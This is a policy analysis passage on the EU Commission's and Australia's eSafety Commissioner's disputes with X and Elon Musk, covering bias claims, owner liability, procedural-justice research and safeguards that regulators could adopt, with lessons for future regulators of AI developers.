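The ban came 18 days after the Commission fined X, yet it did not include Henna Virkkunen, who had signed the decision. She had drawn much less attention to herself than Breton had, but barring a serving commissioner would also have been a much bigger diplomatic step, so her omission does not prove that discretion protects officials.

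American politicians have pressured other officials who dealt with X. In November 2025 the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee asked Inman Grant to give evidence about what he described as threats to Americans' speech. In July 2025 the US Treasury froze any American assets of Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge who had ordered X's suspension, though his role in prosecuting former president Jair Bolsonaro was a larger reason. The Treasury lifted the freeze in December.

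An AI regulator should expect similar pressure if it takes on an American developer with powerful friends. The regulator cannot prevent a visa ban, but it can promise staff legal help, protection and secure jobs if they are targeted for doing their work.

### Whether X has pleaded bias

X had accused the European Commission of partiality before the fine, but over a narrow point. Germany's digital regulator had told the Commission early on that X explained its checkmarks openly on its help pages. X said the Commission had ignored this because it helped X's defence. The Commission replied in its *Commission Decision* (2025) that the German comment came from a quick first look, and that help pages several clicks away did not make the checkmarks any less misleading.

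On 16 February 2026, X's side filed three actions in the EU courts, one of them Musk's own (heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*). Bitdefender reports that X publicly accused the Commission of breaching its rights of defence in ways "suggesting prosecutorial bias". ADF International (2026), a legal advocacy group supporting the appeal, repeats the accusation and cites Breton's public remarks.

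The official summary of X.AI Holdings' case, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), lists eight legal grounds, none of which mentions bias. The fourth alleges breaches of the rights to a fair trial and good administration. EU law includes impartial treatment in good administration, so the company's lawyers might raise bias there. However, the specific complaints under this ground are that the Commission did not properly notify the company of its objections, relied on undisclosed evidence and restricted access to its file.

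Breton's letter would be weak evidence of bias in these appeals. The Commission had reached its preliminary findings a month before he wrote it, and he had left office over a year before the fine. The letter also concerned illegal content, which the fine did not cover. X could make better use of it in the Commission's unfinished case over illegal content, because Breton expressly linked the interview to that case.

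Courts sometimes cancel a decision because an official spoke carelessly, but not always. In 2000 an EU court criticised the Commission for letting the press learn of a planned fine on Volkswagen before the Commission had adopted it, but did not cancel the fine for that reason. An American court was stricter in 1970, after the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission gave a speech that seemed to prejudge a case against Cinderella, a finishing school, while his agency was still deciding it. The court set aside the agency's order and told it to decide again without him. A similar ruling in an AI case could delay the regulator by a year.

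### When an owner is personally liable

A regulator can hold an owner responsible without starting a feud. In October 2024 a Commission spokesperson told Kroet (2024) that the "provider" with duties under the DSA could be a person as well as a company, so Musk could be fined. The Commission adopted that view in December 2025, when it defined the provider of X as three companies and Musk.

The Commission started from the fact that the DSA does not define "provider". It reasoned that if the law bound only the Irish subsidiary that runs X in Europe, the duties would fall on a company that could not change the product without instructions from above. It therefore looked for whoever had decisive influence. X had told the Commission that Musk ultimately controlled X's parent company, and Musk had announced changes to the checkmarks in his own posts.

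The Commission imposed the €120 million fine on the subsidiary "jointly and severally" with the other two companies and Musk, which means it can demand the whole sum from any of them. Yet three days later it said Musk was wrong to claim he had been fined personally (Brandstätter, 2025, *X will have to pay fine, EU Commission says after Musk criticism*). It may have meant that he had no separate fine, but the denial was still misleading and gave him a fair reason to complain, because the decision names him among those who must pay.

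Musk's control also matters for the maximum fine, because the Commission counts the turnover of the whole group he controls. It did not need the larger figure this time. The Irish Times' *EU fines Elon Musk’s X €120m for transparency violations* (2025) cites forecasts that X alone would earn about €2 billion in 2025. At that level the cap would be

6% × €2 billion = €120 million

for each breach, and the largest of the three fines was €45 million.

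X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission has stretched the word "provider" to cover shareholders and fined the company for conduct that took place before it existed. The second objection looks serious, since the breach began in August 2023 and the company became X's ultimate parent only in March 2025. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) traces the Commission's method to EU competition law and notes that this method extends liability up the chain of ownership to Musk.

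Personal liability of this kind is legitimate if it depends on control that the regulator can prove, it applies to every owner with the same control, and the owner can answer the evidence and appeal. The owner's statements about politics or the regulator should make no difference. The Commission has not fully shown that it treats owners with the same control alike. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so if the Commission fines Meta under the DSA without naming him, it will have to explain why. It could reply that Meta has outside shareholders and a board, whereas Musk ran X as a private company, but it should give that explanation before Musk asks for it.

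The same argument would be harder to make under the AI Act, which defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model or has one developed. An owner who only holds shares does not obviously fit that definition. A law requiring a named executive to certify the safety documents would avoid this problem, because the executive would know about the duty before any dispute began.

### Why unfair treatment provokes resistance

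Lawrence Sherman, an American criminologist, proposed in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993) that punishment can make people offend more. He expected this when offenders think a punishment is unfair, have weak ties to whoever imposes it, see it as a rejection of themselves rather than of what they did, and refuse to feel ashamed. Even a deserved penalty can seem unfair if officials are disrespectful. An AI developer's foreign owner would meet most of these conditions after being insulted on television by a prime minister.

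Sherman drew partly on an experiment in Milwaukee in 1987 and 1988. Police responded to 1,200 suspects in minor domestic assault cases with a warning, an arrest and about three hours in custody, or an arrest and about 11 hours in custody, chosen at random. Interviewers asked the arrested suspects how the police had treated them. Those who said the police had not listened to their side were 36% more likely to be reported again for assaulting the same victim within six months. In a later analysis, *Do Fair Procedures Matter?* (1997), Paternoster, Sherman and colleagues found that arrested suspects who felt fairly treated had about as little later violence as those who were only warned.

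The experiment assigned the punishment at random, but not how fairly the police treated the men. Some men may have complained about the police because they were already angrier and more likely to attack again. Men in a police cell are also very different from an AI company with lawyers and shareholders.

Tom Tyler, a psychologist, found a similar pattern among ordinary citizens. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who felt that the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to accept their authority, even when they lost, and those who accepted it reported breaking fewer laws. Tyler called this kind of fair treatment procedural justice, which includes a chance to state your case, neutral decisions, respectful treatment and trust in the official's motives.

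Evidence about organisations is more mixed. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite studied Australian nursing homes in 1994 and found that compliance improved after visits by inspectors who condemned the breach but respected the manager, and worsened when inspectors treated managers as bad people. In 1996 they tested several parts of procedural justice, and only managers' sense of having some control over the process predicted later compliance. Nielsen and Parker's study, described earlier, found better attitudes but no measurable gain in compliance.

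Fair treatment is worth trying, mainly because it takes little effort. It seems most likely to work on a developer's managers and engineers, who must carry out the safety tests and may not share the owner's quarrel with the regulator. It is less likely to persuade an owner who gains followers by defying regulators.

### Which safeguards would have helped

Published criteria for escalation would probably have stopped Breton's letter. If the Commission had said in advance that it threatens interim measures only when it has evidence of a specific breach, Breton would have had to break that rule publicly to send the letter. In Australia, a published test for seeking worldwide removal would have made Inman Grant's lawyers consider other countries' rights before they went to court. The criteria should leave room for emergencies, and they should not be so exact that a developer can stop just short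 of triggering the next sanction.

Having a panel make decisions is less useful if one member can still make threats alone. The Commission as a whole already decides on fines under the DSA, but Breton sent his letter without his colleagues' agreement. A rule requiring joint decisions therefore has to cover public letters as well as sanctions. A panel also doesn't fully protect its members, since the United States revoked the visas of several of Moraes's fellow judges as well as his own. A panel takes longer to act, so the law could let one official issue an urgent order that lapses unless the panel confirms it within a few days.

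A regulator is harder to accuse of bias when different people investigate and decide its cases. The Commission both investigates and decides, whereas Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has used a committee of people outside its investigation teams to decide contested cases. A judge decided the Wakeley case, so neither side could plausibly say that Inman Grant had judged her own case. He ruled against the regulator on the main point but also found little support for X's claim that the notice was invalid, and having a judge decide the case did nothing to reduce the abuse.

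The AI Office has few experts to spare for a second team. It could instead ask outsiders with legal and technical experience to review its larger decisions part-time, provided they do not work for developers.

Full written reasons would help whoever later has to defend a decision. X attacked the Wakeley notice partly because the official who issued it had recorded that the state premier called the stabbing terrorism, which X said was irrelevant. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Powers of Online Safety Act tested in Federal Court case* suggests that regulators may need to explain their reasoning more fully to avoid delays. The Commission did not publish its decision against X, and Fabbri notes that a Republican-led committee of the US House released it instead, in January 2026. If the Commission had published an edited version first, its explanation would have reached the public before its opponents'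 did.

In Australia, Musk and Prime Minister Albanese made their dispute personal even though the regulator had used neutral language. The eSafety Commissioner's *Statement on removal of extreme violent content* (2024) named X Corp, the notice and the deadline, and did not focus on Musk. A regulator cannot stop a prime minister from speaking, but it can ask ministers not to comment on a pending case and explain that their remarks may help the company in court.

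A regulator can more easily prove that it treats rivals equally if it keeps records. Inman Grant promised in a separate case to hold all companies to account "without fear or favour" (eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety statement* (2024)). In the Wakeley case, her staff had stronger evidence than a promise, because they had approached several platforms and went to court only against one that had left the posts up. OpenAI has complained that California's Attorney General singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has. An AI regulator could answer such a complaint with a table of what it asked each developer to do and how each one responded, leaving out trade secrets.

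### The case for a visible regulator

A regulator that avoids all publicity may have nobody to defend it when a powerful owner attacks. Inman Grant was well known, and both main parties supported her in Parliament. Communications Minister Michelle Rowland condemned the threats, and Opposition Leader Peter Dutton called Inman Grant "one of the finest public servants" in the country. An anonymous committee would probably have received less sympathy.

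Allan Fels, who ran Australia's competition regulator until 2003, sought publicity. He often appeared on television, explained the law in plain language and made the agency popular with consumers. Parker and Nielsen named their article on the regulator after him. Business groups complained that he damaged companies' reputations before courts had decided their cases, and a government review in 2003 recommended a code of conduct for the agency's dealings with the media.

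It seems a sensible compromise for a regulator to be highly visible when it explains the law, announces what it has asked of a whole industry or reports a finished case. While a case is open, it should say little beyond naming the company, the alleged breach and the next step. Its head will sometimes have to answer false accusations, but can do so by publishing a document or a date instead of commenting on the company owner's character.

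Some owners will make any case personal. Breton had been gone for over a year when the Commission fined X, and Musk still called for the EU to be abolished, as Pinsent Masons' *European Commission slaps X with €120 million fine* notes. X also closed the Commission's advertising account. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* describes this as retaliation, though X's head of product said the Commission had misused the account. Safeguards are meant to keep the support of judges, the company's own staff and other developers, who are all deciding whether the regulator is being fair, and they will not placate an owner like this.

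An owner's posts can also be a poor guide to what the company will do. *Elon Musk's X loses Australia child protection compliance lawsuit* (Kaye, 2026) calls Inman Grant's agency a frequent target of Musk's attacks, yet X admitted its breach in that case and agreed to a penalty. X's barrister told the judge that the dispute concerned "historic issues relating to the timeliness of provision of information". Such dull language makes it easier for a company to concede without humiliating its owner, and a regulator should accept it as long as the company also hands over the documents.

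The AI Office may inherit the quarrel with Musk if it investigates xAI. It would have one advantage over Breton, because a request for safety tests has much less to do with political speech than a letter about a candidate's interview. But outsiders cannot see a laboratory's private tests, so they have to decide whom to trust, and an official who has spent months insulting the laboratory's owner will find it harder to persuade them.
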